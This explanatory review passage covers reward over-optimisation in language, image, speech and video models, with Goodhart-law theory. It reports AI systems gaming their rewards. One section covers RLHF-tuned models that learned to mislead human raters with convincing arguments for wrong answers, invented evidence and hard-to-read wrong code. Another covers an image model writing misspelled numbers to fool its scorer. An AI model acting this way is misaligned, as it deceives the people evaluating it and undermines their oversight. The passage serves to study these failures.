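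They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, whose losses depend on the same quantity as DPO's: z, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. DPO's loss always falls as z increases. SLiC's loss is flat once z reaches 1, while IPO minimises (z − 1)², so its loss rises again if z exceeds 1. IPO stayed closer to the base model and over-optimised less, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC performed about equally, so penalising z for exceeding a target seems to offer more protection than only ceasing to reward further increases.

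Smaller models over-optimised more. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from the base model at the same settings and began to decline almost immediately. In DPO, a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model, so this result may reflect the same benefit of reward-model size and may not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters.

Training without a separate reward model avoids using a learned scorer on unfamiliar text, but the human preferences still leave most responses unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the base model gives the first two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy could therefore give the three responses probabilities of 0.5,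 0.5 and 0, or of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, in which case it would nearly always produce the response that nobody judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences absent from the data.

Length accounted for only part of the problem in the summarisation runs. Correcting for it changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still declined. The best models also could not be identified from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses had little or no relation to how often its summaries won.

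The PPO law fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Larger and more recent models still over-optimise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation persists across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among samples. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in legal reasoning models, where the failure was partly a loss of ability and partly a switch to a different kind of output. The decline does not always appear within the tested range. *APLOT* (2025) tested best-of-n with Qwen 2.5 models and a 27-billion-parameter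 gold model, and found that the gold score kept rising when a modified reward model chose the responses.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest recent follow-up to the original experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, which corresponds to about 8 nats. The highest gold reward that selection could reach kept rising with the amount of data, though ever more slowly. This held even when they added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels.

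Aouad and colleagues found that a single smooth curve fitted their results from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold near 2,000 that Gao and colleagues saw may be specific to the models and data Gao and colleagues used. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policies, so their results do not show how far PPO or GRPO can optimise a model against a learned reward.

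In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing, using language models as judges. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to imitate the gold model's choices, some by naming the better story directly and others by reasoning first. They then used each judge to train policies with an online form of DPO, in which the judge compares new pairs of stories written by the policy.

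The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by direct judges reached a higher peak in the gold model's ratings. They also declined less after that peak. By the end of the run they had lost an average of 60 Elo points, compared with 130 for the policies trained by reasoning judges. (Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess.) The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain these differences. Among versions of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

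Larger judges helped, as in the earlier work, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and direct judges, the peak gold rating was 1488 for a judge of the same size, 1549 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1719 for one with 14 billion.

Policy size had a larger effect than Gao and colleagues found. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because this one is measured in training steps and the earlier one concerned KL divergence. But a developer who moves to a larger policy cannot assume that the same number of training steps is still safe.

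The gold model's ratings are open to some doubt here. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. Comparing two stories for the same prompt cannot reveal repetition across prompts. Raychev and colleagues also used a different and larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from two of their settings. On the usual Elo scale, the gold ratings imply about 60 wins for the direct judges' policies, but those policies won 42. Part of their advantage may therefore reflect preferences specific to the gold model.

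### Human approval as a proxy

Using people as the gold standard avoids the biases of a gold model, but people also make mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on tasks with known answers, which let them separate what raters approved from what was correct. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

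Wen and colleagues used PPO to tune models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

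The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after PPO. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three settings:

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
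|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their errors were. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so evaluator carelessness does not explain the change. The tuned models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's errors misled people much less.

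Human ratings rose clearly while correctness stayed roughly level. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on human ratings to detect over-optimisation, although it is not quite over-optimisation in the strict sense, because correctness did not clearly fall.

The question-answering half of this evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passage. Under these conditions, a policy has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. In their rerun of the original setup, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

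Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the newer model or the new prompt must have stopped the decline. They had the resources to rerun only this setting, and they did not repeat the human evaluation.

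The original researchers defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies also shorten long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person too busy to check it. But the evaluators in their study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to stand for.

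The programming result is better supported. The code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, though they did not rerun that experiment.

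## What over-optimised image, video and speech generators produce

People can miss a mistake in a well-argued answer, but they often notice immediately when a picture has garish colours or when every image for a prompt shows the same subject in the same pose. Such failures are easy to illustrate but much harder to measure, and researchers have mostly relied on other learned scorers to measure them.

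### Colour, style and unrequested content

Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) is a network trained on people's choices between generated images. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run with HPSv2 as the reward in which the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colours became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. The HPSv2 run failed sooner, which *Pref-GRPO* links to the narrower spread of HPSv2's scores within each group. GRPO divides by that spread, so tiny score differences between similar images become large advantages.

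Clark and colleagues trained an image generator on HPSv2's gradients, without reinforcement learning, and also got more colourful and less photorealistic images. Since two quite different training methods both made images more colourful, the scorer is more likely to be the cause than the training method.

When Black and colleagues used the LAION aesthetics predictor as the reward, their model shifted from naturalistic animal pictures to artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, which probably explains the shift. Whether it counts as damage depends on what the user wanted. Clark and colleagues' model failed more clearly. After tuning on preference scores, it produced detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

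Style can also drift when the reward concerns only content. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the samples became more cartoon-like or artistic. They suggest that the base model may have learned from data in which animals doing human activities are mostly cartoons, or that LLaVA, the vision-language model that judged the pictures, may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation involves a weakness in the scorer, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

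*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a similar drift towards anime and illustration when the prompt did not ask for realism. Its reward model also tended to give higher scores to images of people, and the generator began adding people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any.

### Noise, repeated layouts and anatomy

Some rewards score only a small part of the image, so the rest can get worse without lowering the reward. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render requested text, using no KL penalty and a text-recognition program that scored only the lettering. Text accuracy rose from 58% to 93%, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visible artefacts.

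Image quality can degrade even when the reward is based on the whole picture. Clark and colleagues briefly tried using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, as the reward. The CLIP score improved, but image quality degraded after many training steps.

Layouts can become repetitive too. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, compared several methods for tuning diffusion models, with rewards including an aesthetic score and PickScore. With many of the methods, the images converged on a few high-reward patterns, with similar backgrounds and arrangements of the subject.

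The evidence that over-optimisation causes broken anatomy is weaker. Clark and colleagues show an octopus with more than eight arms, from a run that rewarded images for being hard to compress. That reward is unrelated to anatomy, and image generators make such mistakes without any reward tuning. Attributing the errors to over-optimisation would require counting them before and after training.

### Writing that misleads the judge

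Black and colleagues' counting experiment is the clearest case of a generator exploiting a particular flaw in an image scorer. Given a prompt for six turtles, the tuned model drew eight and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them.

This raised the reward because the number of animals affects it only through LLaVA's description of the picture. A program called BERTScore measures how much of the prompt's meaning appears in that description. If LLaVA reads a misspelling such as "sixx" as "six" and mentions six turtles, the picture gets the same reward as one that really shows six.

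Black and colleagues identify this as a typographic attack, in which writing in an image misleads a model about what the image shows. Researchers had already described such attacks in 2021, so a developer could have tested LLaVA for the weakness before training, for example by adding false captions to ordinary pictures and checking whether the scores changed.

A second vision-language model might make the same mistake, so it would be a poor check on the first. An object detector that counts animals would probably catch this exploit, although it has its own weaknesses.

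### Checking one scorer with another

Black's team also ran an early test for over-optimisation that did not rely on inspecting images by eye. They trained one model on four prompts with ImageReward as the reward, then scored its images with the LAION predictor, averaging over 50 samples per prompt. Within 25,000 calls to the reward, the LAION score had begun to drop for one prompt, "four wolves in the park". They call the over-optimisation significant but "not severe or unreasonably fast", and their sample images at 20,000 calls still looked good.

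The LAION predictor could have missed other damage. It rates an image's appearance without using the prompt, so an attractive picture of three wolves can score as well as one of four. Artwork got the highest ratings in its training data, so it also may not penalise a drift from photographs to illustrations. The steady scores on the other three prompts are therefore only weak evidence that nothing went wrong there.

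Recent work has tracked held-out scores through longer runs. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* used PickScore as the gold measure. PickScore rose with the training reward at first, then stalled or declined. By then the training reward had also levelled off or begun to fluctuate widely, so the result doesn't quite match the textbook pattern, in which the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

*DiT-Reward* (2026) compares two reward models with very different designs. One is built from a diffusion model and scores images in their compressed form. The other, HPSv3, is built on a vision-language model. Both served as rewards for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large under Flow-GRPO, with matched training settings. Reward hacking appeared at a similar stage in both runs, and the paper marks step 1,020 as a common reference point. In this comparison, changing the type of network did not noticeably delay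 the failure. (Step 1,020 here and step 160 in the HPSv2 run are not comparable, because the generators and training settings differ.)

### Diversity collapse

The most common problem is diversity collapse, in which a model gives near-identical outputs for a prompt, whatever random noise it starts from. Each image may look fine, so a user notices only after asking for several.

The mean reward does not measure loss of variety because each image is scored separately. Suppose a base model responds to "a dog" with four different dogs that score 5, 6, 6 and 7. After tuning, it produces four near-copies of the dog that scored 7, so the mean rises from 6 to 7 while the variety disappears. The training objective favours this outcome, since the expected reward is highest when the model produces only its highest-scoring output.

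To measure diversity, researchers generate several images for one prompt and compare them in pairs. He and colleagues convert each image into an embedding e, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculate

diversity = average over all pairs of ( 1 − eᵢ·eⱼ / (|eᵢ||eⱼ|) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Three images with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a diversity of 0.2, and identical images have a diversity of 0. Another common measure, LPIPS, compares an image-recognition network's responses to the two images.

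High diversity does not guarantee quality, since unrelated or badly distorted pictures can be very diverse. Clark and colleagues added LPIPS differences between images to the reward. A large weight on this term made the images in a batch differ more, but they became overly stylised and their aesthetic scores fell.

He and colleagues provide some of the most complete figures for a flow model. They compared the text-rendering run with a second run on GenEval, both using GRPO without a KL penalty:

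| Measure | Base model | Trained on text rendering, 600 steps | Trained on GenEval, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

The diversity figures appear to be the formula's result multiplied by 100. Diversity fell by 17% in one run and 29% in the other. The aesthetic and preference scores also fell, but CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, barely changed and rose slightly after GenEval training. A developer who used only CLIPScore as the held-out scorer would have missed the problem. The GenEval run was more than three times as long, so the table does not show which reward is more harmful.

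The amount of diversity lost also depends on the training method. Yan and colleagues trained several methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 until each had an aesthetic score of about 6, then compared them on other measures:

| Model | Aesthetic score (the reward) | Diversity (LPIPS) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.51 | 0.646 | 21.29 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.643 | 21.12 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.601 | 20.99 |
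| TDPO, another policy-gradient method | 6.07 | 0.517 | 21.31 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 5.97 | 0.653 | 21.56 |

TDPO lost a fifth of the base model's diversity, while DPOK lost almost none at nearly the same reward. This ranking warrants some caution because Yan and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own. Regardless of the ranking, TDPO's PickScore was as high as the base model's, so a developer who relied on PickScore alone would not have noticed a problem. Two other preference scores did fall, ImageReward from 0.916 to 0.676 and HPSv2 from 0.280 to 0.261. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the main damage was to diversity rather than image quality.

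Entropy, a measure of randomness that developers often monitor in language models, is no help here either. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that diversity collapsed under Flow-GRPO while the policy's entropy stayed constant. The mathematics of the sampler explains how this can happen. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian whose entropy, for an image with d coordinates, is

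(d/2) log( 2πe σ² )

The entropy of each denoising step depends on the noise level σ, which the developer sets, and not on the centre of the distribution it samples from, which the network learns. Training can move the centres so that every starting point leads to much the same picture, without changing the entropy of any step. A bonus for high entropy would therefore do nothing to prevent this collapse.

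The collapse also occurs without policy gradients. When Clark and colleagues passed gradients from the LAION predictor directly into the generator, the images improved at first and then became very similar to one another. Dropout, which randomly switched off 95% of the inputs to the scorer's calculation, did not prevent this. *VARD* (2025) reports that earlier methods of this type often collapse into a uniform, low-quality image, and shows an example from training on HPSv2.

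A model that produces less varied images can still satisfy difficult prompts. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the public version that Liu's team had tuned on GenEval. Each model had 128 tries at each of the harder prompts. The tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model never solved, while the reverse was true of only 3. However, the tuned model was trained with a small KL penalty, and these counts do not measure how much its correct images resembled one another.

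*DiverseGRPO* (2025) notes that most reinforcement-learning methods for flow models focus on efficient training and overlook this kind of collapse. A paper that reports only average scores may therefore describe a collapsed model as a success.

### Speech and video

Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *DLPO*, applied these methods to speech. They tuned WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that generates a voice recording from text, for about five and a half hours on eight GPUs. The reward came from UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality from 1 to 5. They also scored the recordings with NISQA, a separate predictor held out from training.

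Two of the methods, DDPO and reward-weighted regression, produced increasingly noisy audio. Their reward, the UTMOS score, also fell, so this was a failure of training rather than over-optimisation. DDPO's score was below 1.5 by the hundredth batch.

Two methods with KL penalties came closer to the definition of over-optimisation, because the proxy score (UTMOS) rose for a while as the held-out score (NISQA) fell. With DPOK, UTMOS rose sharply over the first 40 batches, while NISQA fell from 4.0 to 3.65 over the first 60 and then recovered. With a KL penalty inside the reward, NISQA began to fall after about 100 batches, while UTMOS kept rising until about batch 120, when it reached 3.5, and then fell too. These stretches are short and each batch contained different random texts, so chance may account for some of the difference.

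Chen and colleagues' own method, DLPO, adds the ordinary diffusion training loss to the reward as a penalty. On 200 new texts, it raised UTMOS from 2.90 to 3.65 and NISQA from 3.74 to 4.02. Eleven listeners compared 20 pairs of recordings, each with one from an earlier version of DLPO and one from the base model. They preferred DLPO in 67% of comparisons and the base model in 14%, and heard no clear difference in the rest. This supports the gain from DLPO, but the listeners did not rate the noisy recordings from the other methods, so the only measurements of that damage come from automatic scorers.

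Evidence on video is scarce. A paper by He and colleagues describes generators that exploit a reward through extreme saturation or visual noise, citing *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) and Clark's work on images. They leave open whether their remedy would scale to video models, which need far more computing power.

If a scorer rates video frames one at a time, a clip in which nothing moves can earn a high score. Developers would need to measure motion separately, just as they need a separate measure of diversity for images.

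### How far to trust the evidence

Most of these studies detect damage by checking whether scores from a held-out learned scorer also rose. This works only if the scorers have different weaknesses, and many have a common origin. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, and the LAION predictor is a linear model that takes CLIP's embeddings as input. A generator that exploits a flaw in CLIP could therefore raise both scores without any improvement that people would see.

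Image research also has little comparable to the curves Gao and colleagues fitted for text. The image studies described here typically track one or two held-out scores over a handful of runs. They show that decline happens, but not how a developer could predict when it will start with a new scorer.

Human ratings would help, but the studies that include them are often small. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a single annotator, also an author of the paper, compared images for 30 prompts. Even with an impartial annotator, a 60% preference on 30 prompts would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. *Z-Reward* (2026) has a stronger design. Professional annotators compared images without knowing which model had made them, and favoured the tuned model over its starting point by a net 41.3%. This shows a real improvement at one stage of training, but comparing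 two models cannot show when further training would have started to do harm.

Bhatnagar collected far more human judgements, with 6,371 labels from three non-authors who did not know which model had made each image. The study compared one image from the GenEval-tuned model with the best of 16 from the base model, as chosen by a vision-language model. In the first check, of 398 prompts, people judged the tuned model's images correct 5.5 percentage points more often. The lead was almost twice as large under a detector-based judge similar to the scorer used in training, but there was no lead under a judge based on a vision-language model similar to the one that had picked the base model's images.

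The study measured only how well images matched their prompts. It doesn't test over-optimisation, because it didn't measure whether the images had become uglier or more alike. But it shows how a judge can favour images that a similar model has already selected or rewarded. The detector-based judge wrongly rejected more of the base model's correct images than of the tuned model's. If developers use a held-out scorer of the same type as the reward, the same bias could hide a decline.

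## Why a proxy reward and the intended goal come apart

A proxy reward can be accurate on nearly all of a base model's outputs and still misdirect training, because training changes what the model outputs. The effect is easiest to see in the model that KL-penalised training would produce if the algorithm optimised perfectly.

### The optimum of KL-penalised training

The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model π₀. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises it is

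π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy starts from the base model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, which is known as exponential tilting. When β is 1, an extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. When β is 0.1, it makes the response about 22,000 times as likely.

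*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a proof in a few lines. Solving the formula for π₀ and substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − β D(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π*, the optimal policy under the KL-penalised reward, as a Bayesian posterior. The base model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward. They point out that without the KL term, even a perfect reward would make the model collapse onto the highest-scoring response. The Bayesian reading also distinguishes a reward that defines the wrong target from training that fails to reach the target. Over-optimisation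 is the first kind of failure, so a better training algorithm would only reach the wrong target more reliably. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### A three-answer example

Suppose the base model can give three answers to a prompt. The first is common and worthless, the second is good, and the third is rare and harmful, but the scorer gives it a very high score.

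| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 0.001 | 6 | −3 |

The formula for π* then gives these averages:

| β | Probability of third answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 1.91 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
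| 0.5 | 0.963 | 5.84 | −2.82 | 6.55 |

As β falls from a high value, probability at first moves mostly from the first answer to the second, and the gold reward rises to a peak of about 0.44 near β = 1.5. Below that, the third answer comes to hold most of the probability. At β = 0.5 its weight grows by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000, while the second answer's weight grows by a factor of only 55.

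This scorer would probably have passed a check on the base model's outputs. It is wrong about one output in a thousand, and its scores correlate with the gold reward at 0.89.

The turning point follows from how the two average rewards change as 1/β increases. The average proxy reward changes at a rate equal to its variance, so it never falls. The average gold reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy, which can be negative. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this identity to show when the proxy can improve while the true value stalls or falls. The variance and covariance both depend on the outputs that the current policy produces. In the example, the covariance is 0.34 under the base model but −2.4 at β = 1, so a good correlation before training is weak evidence that the proxy will still track the gold reward later.

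An inaccurate proxy does not necessarily reduce output quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gets every score wrong but still ranks the outputs correctly, so selecting by it never systematically makes them worse.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal, and Gao and colleagues apply these categories to reward models.

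Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidates' skill is usually less exceptional than their height. The choice is disappointing, though still better than picking at random.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose longer answers are better in the reward model's training data, so it learns to prefer length. Training may then produce answers far longer than any in the data, where more length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw policies in other experiments write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation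 and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart can also involve answer length, but for a different reason. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, length predicts quality without causing it. A policy that learns to write longer answers without adding information gets more reward, but its answers don't improve, even if their length stays within the usual range.

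Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or system to manipulate the measure deliberately. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were not capable enough for this kind of manipulation, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for models that were.

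### Why simple noise cannot make the gold reward fall

Regressional Goodhart has a precise form when the proxy P is the gold reward G plus independent noise Z. If G and Z are both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that outputs with a proxy score of x have an average gold reward of

E[G | P = x] = E[G] + ( x − E[G] − E[Z] ) × Var(G) / ( Var(G) + Var(Z) )

Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0. The average gold reward at a given proxy score is then that score multiplied by the gold reward's share of the total variance. If the gold reward and the noise both have a variance of 1, the share is one half, and outputs that score 4 have an average gold reward of 2. If the noise has a variance of 3, the average is 1. The same formula holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within a narrow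 range.

The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score means a higher expected gold reward. Noise of this kind reduces the gain from optimisation, but it cannot make the expected gold reward fall. The gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so either the noise had a different form or another effect contributed. They expect that extremal Goodhart was the main cause.

### Heavy-tailed errors

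Even noise that is independent of quality can undo all the gains if extreme errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose the base model's proxy reward exceeds any threshold t with probability 1/t³. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000. If training raises that share to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 1.5, while the KL divergence from the base model is only 0.013 nats. Raising the share of outputs that score above a million to one in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Still higher thresholds can make the divergence as small as desired for the same gain.

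This does not work with a light-tailed reward. If the probability that the reward exceeds t is e^(−t), the same two changes each raise the average reward by about 1, and each requires about 1 nat.

In the heavy-tailed case, at least 99.9% of the outputs come from the same distribution as before, so the average gold reward barely changes unless the gold reward also has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors and the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the base model. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it is close to zero for these policies. The tilted optimum also does not exist when the proxy is heavy-tailed, because Z is infinite for every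 β.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that both the proxy reward and the KL divergence would keep growing, in which case the gold reward might grow too. Strictly speaking, a language model with a limited output length can't have a heavy-tailed reward, because it has a finite number of possible outputs and so a highest score. In practice, extreme scores could still have the same effect if they are large and common enough.

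The available measurements suggest that reward-model scores are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

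They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by about 13 nats, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible sequence, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments add heavy tails artificially.

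Heavy-tailed errors are a poor explanation for the declines observed so far. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gold reward keeps growing as the KL penalty weight β approaches zero, provided that the gold reward has no upper limit and the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They suspect that declines occur in practice because the errors are not independent of the gold reward.

### Errors that depend on quality

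A reward model may be less reliable on bad outputs than on good ones, for instance because it saw few bad outputs of a particular kind. This alone can make true quality decline as optimisation continues, even if the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs and noisy only for middling ones, so the highest scores eventually all belong to middling outputs with large positive errors.

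Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, work out the possible outcomes for best-of-n. As in the earlier KL calculation, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, where u is its rank by proxy score. If Q(u) is the average gold reward at that rank, the expected gold reward of the best of n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top ranks as n grows. With n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% by proxy score. Gui and colleagues prove that V can turn downwards only if Q does, so a decline requires the highest-scoring responses to be worse than those ranked somewhat lower.

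For a gold reward with an upper limit, the outcome depends on the errors:

| Errors in the proxy | Gold reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and longer tails), independent | Levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Eventually returns to the base model's average |
| Normal, but most variable on bad outputs | Can end below the base model's average |

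El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They also find that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution.

Average accuracy does not show whether a proxy falls into the last case in the table. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, best-of-n performance declined even though the proxy had a rank accuracy of 83%.

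The researchers found few declines with real reward models. In public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, all the failures were in code generation. In a separate test, the researchers used four reward models to select from up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. None showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When one model was given only the answers to a set of competition problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 answers and then fell by 6 percentage points. The drop nearly disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format and masked the question, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing information.

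These tests cannot rule out a later decline. A defect in the top 0.1% of responses has little effect until the set contains nearly 1,000 responses, so a set of 32 or 256 would probably not reveal it. Reinforcement learning can also cause a model to frequently produce responses that would almost never appear in such a set.

### Hackable and correlated rewards

Skalse and colleagues asked whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if each policy is a fixed set of rooms to clean.

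The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and, half the time, also cleans the attic, so it earns an average true reward of 1.5 and an average proxy reward of 0.5. Another policy always cleans only the attic and earns 1 on both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

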